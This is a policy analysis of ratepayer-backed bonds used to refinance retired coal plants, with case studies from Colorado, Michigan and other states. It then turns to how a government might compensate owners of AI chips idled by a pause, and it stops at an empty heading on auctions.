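Customers save $15.4 million, but shareholders lose $23.8 million. The shareholders' loss would be $22.5 million at a 9 percent return and $25 million at 10 percent. If customers would otherwise have repaid the balance in equal installments over twenty years, shareholders lose about $249 million in profit in total.

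That total exaggerates the harm, because shareholders get their $250 million back at once and can invest it elsewhere. If other investments of similar risk also pay 9.5 percent, shareholders lose nothing. If those investments pay only 7.5 percent, the present value of the loss is about $33 million. So the utility's reluctance depends on how far its allowed return exceeds what shareholders could earn elsewhere. Utilities' resistance to the bonds suggests they think the gap is worth protecting.

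### When the returned cash can make up for it

Supporters of the bonds often answer that the utility can invest the proceeds in new facilities that earn a return, which they call "capital recycling". A rule like Michigan's, which requires the utility to use the proceeds to retire debt and equity, doesn't prevent this, because the utility can raise new capital for the project.

In the example, a new $500 million wind farm financed the same way would restore the $23.8 million profit in its first year. If customers paid for it over thirty years, shareholders would earn $368 million in total, more than they gave up on the coal plant. The utility gains if the bonds let it build a project it could not otherwise have financed or persuaded the commission to approve. Customers also gain if they need the wind farm, but they have to pay for it on top of the bond charge.

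If the utility was going to build the wind farm anyway, the benefit is much smaller. Without the bonds, it would have sold $250 million of new shares and earned a return on both the old plant and the wind farm. With the bonds, it avoids selling the shares but earns a return only on the wind farm. Its total profit is lower, although each existing share earns about the same.

Recycling fails altogether if the utility has no new assets to invest in. The commission may want it to buy replacement power from other companies, as Michigan's commission did for at least half of the new capacity after Karn, or demand may be too flat to justify another plant. The utility then returns the cash to its investors and shrinks.

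In October 2026, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, announced a five-year, $70 billion investment plan that includes 9.2 gigawatts of renewable power and 2.3 gigawatts of storage (Penrod, 2026, *Xcel Energy rolls out $70B, 5-year capital plan focused on renewables*). The plan covers all the states Xcel serves. Coal bonds would supply a little of that money, but Xcel apparently intends to build these projects without them.

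That is a change from 2019, when Sanzillo, finance director of the research group IEEFA, argued in *Colorado's Energy Impact Assistance Act Is Short-sighted* that Xcel did not need to raise cash by selling bonds. Xcel's chief executive had said of the bill Sanzillo was criticizing, the second that failed, that "we've achieved the goals of securitization through our own efforts". Sanzillo's main objection was that utilities can profit from keeping uneconomic plants open, so a law that leaves the choice to them won't close plants faster. That objection applies equally to the act. About half of Colorado's coal capacity belonged to municipal and cooperative utilities, which have no shareholders and already borrow cheaply, so bonds would save their customers little.

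Sanzillo's prediction that utilities would show little interest has held up well. One proposed remedy was an expiry date for the bond program, which might have pushed utilities to decide. Another was to let the commission reduce what customers owe when a plant's market value falls below its book value. That would have saved customers more than bonds would, but it would have had the usual drawback of a disallowance.

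### The attempt to make utilities apply

COPRRR is a state office that reviews Colorado's regulators. In October 2025, its *2025 Sunset Review* (2025) recommended letting the commission direct investor-owned electric utilities to use bonds when this would lower customers' costs. House Bill 26-1326, a bill to renew the commission again, included the proposal when it was introduced in March 2026.

Under the bill, the commission could have ordered a utility to apply, then issued a financing order requiring it to recover a closed plant's cost through bonds. The commission would first have had to find the costs reasonable and "in the interest of ratepayers". The bill would have removed the utility's protection for choosing ordinary rates. It would also have widened the costs that bonds could cover to "any pretax costs approved by the commission", which could have included costs well beyond those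 of closed power plants.

Clare Valentine of Western Resource Advocates told lawmakers that utilities "have incentives to avoid securitization because it can decrease their profits", according to Colorado Politics' *Regulators could force Xcel customers to pay for troubled Comanche 3* (2026). Valentine wanted commissioners to be able to step in when bonds would serve customers better, but admitted the tool was not "magical". The commission's director, Rebecca White, also supported the change. The example above supports Valentine's point, since the utility decides whether to use the bonds and loses its return if it does.

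Sarah Montalbano of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that state policy causes many of the losses. She argued that lawmakers make plants uneconomic or force them to close, and the commission then compels utilities to "write down those government-created losses". In her view, this turns bonds that began as a protection for customers into a way to carry out the legislature's goals.

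The utility would get its whole balance back in cash, so "write down" is the wrong description. It would lose only the future return, and full repayment is a generous price for a plant worth less than its book value. The 2019 act was also meant to help finance the move to renewable energy, so it was never purely about protecting customers. But Montalbano's concern about political incentives is reasonable. Spreading the cost of an early closure over thirty years makes it less noticeable to voters, so lawmakers may be quicker to order closures. The loose definition of eligible costs made this problem worse, and a bill limited to closed power plants would have been easier to defend.

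Montalbano (2026) reports in *Colorado's PUC Sunset Bill Lost Its Worst Provisions* that utilities also warned that compulsory bonds would hurt their credit and make it more expensive to borrow for other projects. The concern has some basis, because Moody's counts such bonds as part of the utility's debt. Replacing the balance in the example would therefore add $250 million to what the utility appears to owe. Voluntary bonds have the same effect, but compulsion adds uncertainty because investors wouldn't know which of the utility's assets the commission might refinance next.

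Compulsory bonds could also discourage closures. Under the current act, a utility that closes a plant can ask to keep earning a return on the balance. If it expected the commission to order bonds instead, it would have a reason to keep the plant running. This matters less where the state has already fixed the closing date. Colorado requires Xcel to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2030, so compulsory bonds there would mostly save customers money on closures that were coming anyway.

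The bill cleared its first committee on April 23 by 9 votes to 4, along party lines. Xcel, business groups and labor groups opposed the bond proposal, according to KUNC's *Bill reauthorizing utilities commission passes, stripped of some contentious provisions* (2026), and lawmakers removed it before the House's final vote. The governor signed the rest on May 29, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *Governor Signs Bill to Modernize the Public Utilities Commission* (2026). As passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1326* (2026) extends the commission to 2033 and leaves the bond act unchanged. Colorado utilities therefore still decide whether to apply.

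Lawmakers did find another use in the same session for the bonds, which Colorado had adopted to help retire coal plants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1226* (2026), a utility may apply for them to cover the cost of obeying a federal order to keep a plant available after its planned closing date, such as the orders for Craig Unit 1.

### Comanche 3

Comanche 3, near Pueblo, is the obvious candidate for coal bonds in Colorado. It is the state's largest coal unit, at 750 megawatts. Xcel spent $1.3 billion building it and opened it in 2010, when companies elsewhere were canceling coal projects. It was out of service for an average of about 91 days a year in its first decade.

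A major failure shut the unit down on August 12, 2025. Colorado Politics reported that repairs would cost $15 million to $26 million, that Xcel would pay about $4.6 million of that after insurance, and that the unit was expected to restart in mid-July 2026. *Xcel's coal plant has been offline for a year* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the unit was still offline a year after the failure and that a consumer group feared customers would have to pay for the repairs and related power costs. Xcel has said that repairing the unit and running it until its planned closure around 2030 is the cheapest way to keep the power supply reliable in the near term.

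It is unclear how much customers still owe for Comanche 3, or whether Xcel and the commission have agreed how to recover it. In 2019 Sanzillo put the balance on all of Xcel's steam plants in Colorado, most of them coal-fired, at $2.1 billion as of the end of 2015, but that figure is old and doesn't separate out Comanche 3. As a rough estimate, if customers were repaying the $1.3 billion construction cost in equal installments, they would owe $650 million in 2030 on a 40-year schedule, or about $870 million on a 60-year one. Later investment in the unit would raise these figures, and any accelerated depreciation would lower them.

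Bonds for a balance of that size would save customers $20 million to $27 million in the first year, under the same assumptions as in the $500 million example. Shareholders would lose $31 million to $41 million of profit. Customers would probably owe most of the money for the unit even without compulsory bonds, although the Colorado Politics headline suggests that the bonds would make them pay for it for decades. The main risk is the length of the bond, since a 32-year bond issued in 2030 could leave customers paying until 2062.

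Xcel might be able to use the bonds before Comanche 3 closes. The act lets the commission set a date for the bonds that doesn't depend on when the plant retires, provided it has already approved the retirement. Customers could then start saving while the plant was still running. The drawback is that Xcel would get its money back before closing the plant, and the closing date could slip.

Xcel was due to retire the neighboring Comanche 2 at the end of 2025, but after Comanche 3 failed, the commission let Comanche 2 run for another year (Colorado Public Utilities Commission, 2026). By November 2026 there was a proposed agreement to keep it available through 2027 (Best, 2026, *How long should Xcel keep this coal plant running?*). Cheaper financing for the old units would not have replaced the 750 megawatts lost when Comanche 3 failed.

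## Whether the bonds have closed plants sooner

Colorado's utilities set closing dates for the Comanche and Craig coal plants without selling any coal bonds, so closures don't require the bonds, though they might still help. Supporters say the bonds save customers money, bring closures forward and keep old plants closed, and each claim needs different evidence. Bonds can make a closure cheaper even if the plant would have closed on the same day without them, and paying off a plant doesn't stop anyone from ordering it to keep running.

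### The bonds sold so far

The table lists bond sales for coal plants through 2025, though it may be missing some recent ones. Capacities are approximate and cover whole units, even where the utility owned only a share. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the savings are forecasts made before each sale.

| Plant | Megawatts | Closed | Bonds sold | Amount | Interest (%) | Forecast saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
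| Michigan: Cobb, Weadock, Whiting | 950 | April 2016 | July 2014 | 378 | 1.3 to 3.5 | about 100 |
| Michigan: River Rouge | 270 | May 2021 | March 2022 | 236 (with tree trimming) | 2.6 and 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Michigan: St. Clair, Trenton Channel | 1,600 | 2022 | Nov. 2023 | 602 | 5.97 and 6.09 | at least 51.5 |
| Michigan: Karn 1 and 2 | 515 | mid-2023 | Dec. 2023 | 646 | about 5.3 | 124 |
| New Mexico: San Juan 1 and 4 | 847 | June and Sept. 2022 | Nov. 2023 | 343 | 5.91 | 18 a year |
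| Colorado | none | | | | | |
| Indiana: A.B. Brown | 490 | Oct. 2023 | June 2023 | 341 | 5.03 and 5.17 | 60 |
| Missouri: Asbury | 200 | March 2020 | Jan. 2024 | 305 (with storm costs) | 4.94 and 5.09 | 25 |
| Missouri: Rush Island | 1,180 | Oct. 2024 | Dec. 2024 | 476 | 4.85 | no figure |
| Wisconsin: Pleasant Prairie | 1,190 | April 2018 | May 2021 | 119 (pollution controls only) | 1.58 | 40 |
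| Louisiana: Dolet Hills | 650 | Dec. 2021 | March 2025 | about 305 | no figure | no figure |
| Kentucky: Big Sandy 2 | 800 | 2015 | June 2025 | 478 (with storm and power costs) | no figure | no figure |

The Indiana terms come from CenterPoint Energy's *SIGECO Securitization I, LLC 2023 Securitization Bonds*. The savings figures for Indiana and Missouri come from RMI. The San Juan figure comes from comparing the legislative analyst's 2019 estimates of what customers would pay each year with and without bonds.

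In 2022 RMI counted 2.7 gigawatts of coal capacity that utilities had both retired and refinanced with bonds. That was about 5 percent of the nearly 50 gigawatts of coal capacity in the ten states whose laws allowed such bonds. Utilities and others had proposed retiring and refinancing another 13 gigawatts this way. The plants in the table add up to about 8.7 gigawatts, so the total has roughly tripled. By September 2025 thirteen states had laws allowing the bonds, according to RMI's *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025).

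This is still small compared with coal's overall decline. RMI expected owners to close more than 12 gigawatts in 2022 alone, more than the total in the table. *Mitigating Stranded Asset Risks to Utility Customers*, a report by NARUC, the national association of state utility commissioners, lists another 8.9 gigawatts of closures planned for 2023. Coal's share of US electricity fell from 51.7 percent in 2000 to about 19.5 percent, according to the same report, and most of that fall happened without coal bonds.

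States that authorize coal bonds don't always use them. Idaho had authorized them by 2022 but had not used them, although RMI estimated that they could save Idaho Power's customers $63 million on the Jim Bridger plant compared with accelerated depreciation.

North Carolina went further than most states in 2021 by requiring bonds for half the remaining value of certain coal plants. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Financing for certain storm and coal plant retirement recovery costs*, which lawmakers amended in July 2025, now covers the whole balance. It applies only to "subcritical" plants, an older design that turns no more than 37 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. The law also addresses part of the problem that arose at San Juan. If customers are still paying for a closed plant through ordinary rates, the utility can't add its cost of capital for that period to the bonds.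 Any depreciation they pay in the meantime would apparently not be dealt with until a later rate case.

### What customers have saved

The known interest rates on the bonds run from under 2 percent to just over 6 percent, while a utility's cost of capital is usually 7 to 9 percent. Customers have therefore almost certainly paid less than if the utility had earned its full return on the same balance for the same period. The size of the saving is much harder to determine because the published figures are forecasts, and higher interest rates cut the estimate for Karn by about two-thirds.

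The A.B. Brown bonds may have done better. They carry an average rate of about 5.1 percent, and the last payment is due in 2041. If the owner's pre-tax cost of capital were 7.4 percent, as at Karn, level payments over eighteen years would save about $54 million in present value before fees. That is close to the $60 million forecast, but the long repayment period makes the result look better, because discounting at 7.4 percent gives little weight to payments in the late 2030s.

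The best-known savings figure for San Juan looks wrong. In 2021 RMI predicted that bonds and cheaper replacement power together would save PNM's customers nearly $80 million in 2023, or $6.87 a month for an average household. RMI's 2025 toolkit repeats both numbers but says the customers "saved" the money. RMI seems to have reported its forecast as a result, since the bonds existed for only the last six weeks of 2023 and can't have given customers a full year's savings.

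### Closures that came first

In nine of the eleven cases, the plant closed before the bonds were sold. The gap was about two months at Rush Island, three years at Pleasant Prairie and ten years at Big Sandy. The bonds could still have influenced these closures, because an owner might close a plant expecting bonds to follow. The owner's expectations when it decided to close are therefore better evidence than the date of the sale.

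The bonds do not appear to have sped up the closure of Wisconsin's Pleasant Prairie plant. We Energies closed it in 2018 and, according to RMI, first proposed that customers pay off the balance through ordinary rates. The company agreed to refinance $100 million with bonds only in November 2020, as part of a settlement. Eisenberg and Winston credit Wisconsin's bond law with helping to retire the plant, but that is hard to reconcile with the order of events.

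In other states, utilities decided to close plants before a law allowed the bonds. Missouri had no law for coal bonds when Asbury closed, and neither did Kentucky when Big Sandy's Unit 2 closed. PNM was already planning to leave San Juan two years before New Mexico passed its act. By 2020, the owner of A.B. Brown had decided to close it, a year before Indiana created its pilot program for that one plant.

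Michigan has had a usable bond law throughout, but Consumers Energy didn't need the promise of bonds to propose closing Karn. Its first plan, in 2018, would have left customers paying off the units through ordinary rates. Environmental and consumer groups objected, and the settlement replaced those payments with bonds. The groups' objections may not have changed when the units closed.

J.H. Campbell, a larger Michigan plant with the same owner, is the most useful comparison. In 2022 Consumers Energy agreed to close it in 2025, many years ahead of schedule. The company could have asked for bonds under the law it used at Karn. Instead, the settlement let it recover the undepreciated balance through ordinary rates as a regulatory asset, with a 9 percent return for shareholders, somewhat less than they earned on other investments. Consumers Energy therefore agreed to two early closures within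 a few years, one with bonds and one without. The possibility of bonds may have helped the other parties bargain the return down. If so, it benefited customers even though no bonds were sold for Campbell.

Rush Island is probably the best candidate for a closure that bonds made easier. A federal court had found that Ameren Missouri violated the Clean Air Act by rebuilding parts of the plant without the required permits, and had ordered it to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. In December 2021, a few months after Missouri passed its bond law, Ameren said it would close the plant instead. The court order forced the company to choose, but Ameren knew when it chose that the law had made closing cheaper for customers. The 2014 Michigan bonds also came before the closures they paid for, although new environmental rules were already pushing those units toward closure.

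On this evidence, the bonds have probably brought forward few closing dates so far. This is not very surprising, since in most states the utility decides whether to apply, and it would lose its return by doing so. Cheaper financing can remove an objection when a commission or a court is already pressing for a closure, but it gives the owner little reason to act when nobody is.

### What a comparison of states would need

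Reviewing individual cases can't settle whether bonds have closed plants sooner, because it leaves out plants that stayed open for lack of bonds. The NARUC report covers how to reduce the cost of closures rather than when they happen. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied whether regulation slows closures, not whether bonds speed them up.

Simply comparing closure rates between states with and without bond laws would probably be misleading. Legislatures tend to pass these laws when a plant is already likely to close, as in New Mexico and Indiana, so the laws would appear to cause the closures that prompted them. New Mexico's act also set clean power targets and limited coal plant emissions, and closure dates can't be used to separate the effects of those measures from the effects of the bonds.

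A better study would follow individual generating units and test whether owners chose earlier planned closing dates after a law passed. Owners report those dates to the federal Energy Information Administration every year. The study would have to account for each unit's age, its running costs, local power prices and any deadline for installing pollution controls. Planned dates would also be more informative than actual ones after 2025, when federal orders began to keep plants open.

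A sharper test is to compare plants by their undepreciated balance. Bonds should matter a lot for a plant with $600 million outstanding and hardly at all for one that customers have nearly paid off. If the laws work, closing dates should move up more for plants with large balances than for others in the same state, and that difference should be larger than in states without a law. Municipal and cooperative plants could be a further check, since they face similar fuel prices but gain little from the bonds.

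Michigan would be especially useful in such a study because it passed its law in 2000 for reasons unrelated to coal closures. But with only thirteen states and about a dozen bond sales, even a careful study might miss a modest effect.

### The orders that kept Campbell open

Campbell was due to close at the end of May 2025. Days before, the US Department of Energy used its emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order the plant to stay available. Each order lasts about 90 days, and the department has kept renewing them. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for Craig in Colorado, Centralia in Washington, and F.B. Culley and R.M. Schahfer in Indiana.

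In May 2026, Michigan's attorney general put the cost to customers of keeping Campbell open at $180 million (Allnutt, 2026, *'Weekend at Bernie's' coal plant costs ratepayers $180 million*). By September it was about $259 million, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). By November the owner said it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The environmental law group Earthjustice cites a company estimate of over $600,000 a day. A year at that rate costs about $219 million, more than the $124 million that Karn's bonds were supposed to save over their whole life.

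These running costs are separate from the undepreciated balance, which Consumers Energy's own customers must still pay. In 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power, approved a formula that spreads the running costs across utilities in the northern and central parts of the Midwest's regional grid. So customers in other states are helping to pay for a plant that Michigan had decided to close, which may be one reason Illinois and Minnesota joined Michigan in challenging the first order.

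On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the states and environmental groups in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). According to the opinion, Michigan's commission and the regional grid operator had approved the plant's closure after finding that new sources would more than replace its output. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The court saw no real emergency that justified the department's use of it.

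The department answered that its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. It pointed out that Campbell supplied over 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, during severe winter storms. That shows the plant was useful, but not that there would have been blackouts without it, because the grid might have drawn on other plants.

Campbell stayed open after the ruling. On November 13 the department issued a seventh order, which runs to February 12, 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). It also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bridge Michigan, *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, 2026). A group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid"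 (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court denied the request in early December (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order*, 2026).

The timing helps the department even when it loses in court. The order that the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier, and the plant had since been running under newer orders. The court's refusal to rehear the case makes further renewals harder to defend. Howland (2026), in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, describes a ruling about the department's wider practice, but the other plants have separate cases.

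Craig Unit 1 was due to close at the end of 2025. It was already out of service with a broken valve when its order arrived, so its owners faced repairing a unit they had planned to close. At Centralia, FERC decided Northwest utilities must pay nearly $20 million for a 90-day order even though the unit produced no power, according to *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit* (Howland, 2026).

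None of the plants on Jones Day's list had been refinanced with coal bonds. But the federal orders applied to plants that were about to shut, and most of the plants in the table had shut years before, so their absence from the list doesn't show that the bonds kept them closed. Most state bond laws require a plant to retire, but a state law can't stop a federal order. The state pledge protects the bondholders' charge but doesn't cover the plant. A.B. Brown's owner sold its bonds about four months before the plant closed. A federal order in those months would have left customers paying off a plant that was still burning coal, after its owner had been repaid.

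Demolition is a better safeguard, because a demolished plant can't be ordered back into service. Bonds can help pay for it, as Michigan's 2014 issue did.

### Whether full repayment rewards bad investments

Critics object that the bonds bail out shareholders, who already earned a higher return for bearing the risk of a bad investment. If utilities expect the same treatment next time, they have less reason to be careful. The worry also applies to gas. RMI, which supports the bonds, warned in 2022 that utilities were still building gas plants that might close early too, and that not building them would be cheaper than refinancing them later.

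The usual reply is that regulators had already approved the spending, so customers would have owed the money even without the bonds. That is right if the commission would otherwise have let the utility recover the full balance through ordinary rates, but the argument is much weaker if the commission might have refused part of it, because a financing order permanently prevents the commission from doing so.

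Whether the bonds were better for customers depends on how likely the commission was to disallow part of the balance without them. At 5.3 percent interest over eight years, bonds save customers about $7.9 million in present value on every $100 million, before fees. If the commission had instead soon disallowed half the balance, customers would have saved $50 million, so they would have done better on average without the bonds if the chance of that was above roughly 16 percent. At the 1.776 percent rate once forecast for Karn, the chance would have to be above 41 percent. The case for repaying owners in full was therefore stronger when interest rates were low.

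The reply seems mostly convincing in Michigan, where the commission had approved the spending and showed little sign of wanting to revisit it. It is less convincing in New Mexico, because PNM had recovered only half the balance on San Juan's other two units. Rush Island is even harder to defend. That plant's life was shortened by a court's finding that the company had broken the law, rather than by an unforeseeable change in the market, and approval of the original investment is not a reason for customers to bear the cost of a violation.

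A commission could allow cheap financing without requiring customers to repay the full balance. It would have to decide how much customers should owe before issuing the financing order, and then let the utility refinance only that amount. North Carolina's law comes close to this, since it has the commission determine the coal costs in a separate proceeding, but it also sets the starting point at 100 percent of book value.

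## What a buyout of compute would have to pay for

When a utility commission decides what customers owe for a closed coal plant, it can start from a balance it approved years earlier. No regulator has approved the cost of AI chips or promised their owners a return. A government that wanted to compensate compute owners during an AI pause would first have to work out who had lost money and how much.

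The question of what a buyout would have to pay for may need an answer fairly soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the US and China jointly control the supply of new chips and keep all chips in data centers that both can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that lawmakers in Congress and New York have proposed halting data center construction. This policy differs from a pause and might even benefit existing compute owners by making their hardware scarcer.

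*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that may be the closest thing to a published buyout proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Each country would have 120 days to move all its clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models.

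According to an appendix, governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them in secret. The passage includes no method for setting these prices, so the sums below are only illustrations.

US law might require some payment anyway. Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. A rule that restricts property without seizing it is a harder case. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains the tests courts apply, though it is about trade secrets rather than chips. A rule that wipes out all economically beneficial use of a property may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner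 lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of action the government took. An order to switch chips off would be much closer to a taking than a limit on training would be. But one judge has argued that the automatic rule covers only land, and the government doesn't always have to pay when it acts in an emergency.

### Who would lose money

The largest compute owners could probably survive a pause, but they have the most at stake. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. This spending covers buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, as well as chips.

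Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also made future spending commitments of over $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an automatically generated item on a Chinese financial news site. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The commitments include leases, construction and energy as well as equipment. A payment based on the chips a company already has would not cover most of these commitments.

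Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out have much less room for error. CoreWeave, the best-known of them, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its net interest expense was $846 million, or 23 cents of every dollar of revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*). CoreWeave would still owe that interest if the rent stopped. At interest rates of 8 to 10 percent, it implies roughly $34 billion to $42 billion of debt. CoreWeave also plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, about three times its expected revenue.

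Lenders would share the loss. The research institute Data & Society (2026) notes that the rental and resale values of chips used as collateral for data center loans fluctuate, and could fall sharply if the cash stopped coming in. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, warns that a collapse in AI investment could resemble the 2008 financial crisis. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the financial damage from a pause, but it supports protecting lenders more than shareholders.

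AI developers can lose money on hardware they don't own. Customers of CoreWeave, which rents out chips, have contracted to pay it about $132.5 billion for future service. If those contracts remained binding during a pause, the customers would pay for capacity they couldn't fully use. If a pause released them, CoreWeave would bear the loss. A government would therefore have to check the contracts before paying anyone, because compensating both CoreWeave for lost rent and its customers for unusable capacity would mean paying for the same chips twice.

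### Three measures of the loss

Suppose a company buys chips for $100 billion and writes off the cost in equal installments over five years. After two years their book value is $60 billion. If a pause then idles them for two years, their book value falls to $20 billion. By this measure the company loses $40 billion, or $50 billion if it is also owed a 10 percent return on the remaining balance each year.

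The five-year life is an assumption, and large buyers don't agree on it. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Chips can lose value long before they stop working because newer ones do the same work for less.

For illustration, the next table assumes that rent after power and staff costs falls by 30 percent a year. First-year rent would have to be $44.7 billion for the chips to return 10 percent a year on their $100 billion price. Market value is the present value of the remaining rent. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

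| Year | Net rent | Book value at end | Market value at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 80 | 65.3 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 60 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 40 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |

A pause in years 3 and 4 would cost the owner $37.2 billion in rent, or about $33 billion in present value. The chips' market value should also fall by about $33 billion. A buyer would pay $40.6 billion for them just before the pause. Just after it began, if everyone knew it would last exactly two years, a buyer would pay $8.1 billion, the present value of the fifth year's rent.

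In practice nobody would know how long the pause would last, so the market price might fall nearly to zero. An owner paid for that fall would make a large profit if the pause ended early. Lost rent is closer to the actual harm, but it depends on a forecast of what the chips would have earned. If rents had held steady instead of falling, the lost rent over the same two years would have been $52.8 billion. Book value is the easiest of the three measures to audit, but in this example it overstates the owner's loss.

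All these figures assume the chips earn nothing. If owners could run existing models and still collect three-quarters of the normal rent, the lost rent would drop from $37.2 billion to $9.3 billion. They might collect less, because chips that had been training models would compete for the same customers and push rents down. Lower rents would also hurt companies whose chips had never trained anything, and the government would have to decide whether to compensate them too.

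The bill therefore depends heavily on what a pause still allows. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, partly because governments would otherwise have to restrict the use of existing models as well as training. So a late pause could cost compute owners far more than an early one, even if it idled the same chips for the same time.

### Paying owners to wait

When a coal plant closes for good, the utility can calculate the remaining balance that day, and one payment can settle it. Paying off chips at the start of a pause would be a gamble, because no one would know how long the pause would last. If the government paid the owner the $60 billion book value and the pause ended after six months, the owner would have both the money and working chips.

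A standby payment, made only while the chips are idle, avoids this. In the example, it would be about $1.8 billion a month in the first year of the pause and $1.3 billion a month in the second. It would end when the owner could use the chips freely again. The payment should fall on a schedule fixed in advance. If it stayed at $1.8 billion while the amount the chips could earn declined, the owner would come to prefer the pause and might lobby to prolong it.

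The payment should cover only the rent that owners can't replace, so those who ran existing models would get less. Owners might therefore turn away permitted work to collect more. Paying them a fixed share of the estimated lost rent, whatever they actually earned, would leave them a reason to find customers.

Standby payments make less sense for a long pause. Scher and colleagues think a halt might last decades, and today's chips would be obsolete well before it ended. If the pause outlasted the chips in the example and they couldn't do other work, the payments would total $47.9 billion, the rent for all three remaining years. The government might then as well buy the chips for their market value of $40.6 billion, which would be much more like a coal closure.

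Either way, the government would need to know that the chips it was paying for existed and stayed idle. The draft treaty would provide some of this information by requiring each country to submit a register of its large clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and serial numbers where available. Owners would need approval to move chips, which would make it harder to take the money and pass the hardware to another user, the problem that PNM's plan for Four Corners raised. Inspectors would also have to test the chips so that the government didn't pay standby rates for broken ones, which the treaty treats as functional until someone certifies their destruction.

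Paying for a developer's hardware would not compensate it for losing its lead over rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Even in a worldwide pause, companies below the training limit could keep improving until they reached it. The leader might have expected its advantage to bring in far more than the rent on its chips. Compensating it for that loss would mean putting a price on profits that may never come, and the largest payments would go to the companies that had raced hardest.

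It seems right not to pay developers for losing their lead, but this limits what a buyout can achieve. A cloud company that mostly rents out chips might drop its opposition to a pause if it recovered its costs, but a developer that expected to win the race probably wouldn't. Chipmakers would lose orders and researchers might lose their work, but paying for idle chips wouldn't compensate them because they don't own any.

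Owners who complied with the treaty could also lose their chips if their own government broke it. A version of the treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that gathering chips together would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty.

### Book value with a cut-off date

A promise to repay book value would make building data centers less financially risky. Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data center and sees a 30 percent chance of a pause that would make it worthless. Without compensation, the expected loss is $3 billion, which might be enough to stop the project. If the government guarantees the book value, that risk disappears and the company builds. The promise would then increase both the amount of hardware that a pause has to idle and the amount the government has to pay.

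The usual answer is a cut-off date, with no payment for chips that arrive later. The date would have to be earlier than the announcement, because the four largest spenders invest about $70 billion a month at the third-quarter pace, and even a short warning could add a lot to the eligible total. Companies that expected a cut-off might still buy early, but they wouldn't know which purchases would count.

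Orders that companies placed before the date but received after it are harder to deal with. Excluding them would hurt buyers that couldn't cancel, but including them could make the buyout cover much of the $3 trillion in commitments. Contracts are also easier to inflate or backdate than records of delivered chips with serial numbers. A compromise would be to pay only the cost of canceling such orders, up to a limit.

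The government would also have to choose the depreciation schedule itself. An owner bought out after two years would want a long schedule, because the chips in the example would have a book value of $67 billion on a six-year schedule and only $50 billion on a four-year one. An owner getting standby payments based on depreciation would want a short schedule, because each idle year would bring $25 billion on a four-year schedule and $17 billion on a six-year one. If each company could pick its schedule after learning the type of payment, the government would overpay in either case. The price of the Palisades buyout in Michigan also depended heavily on the assumptions behind it.

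Even careful accounts would show only what a company spent, which may be more than the chips can still earn. Audited book value therefore works better as a cap on the total an owner can receive than as the price.

### Buying idle time at auction

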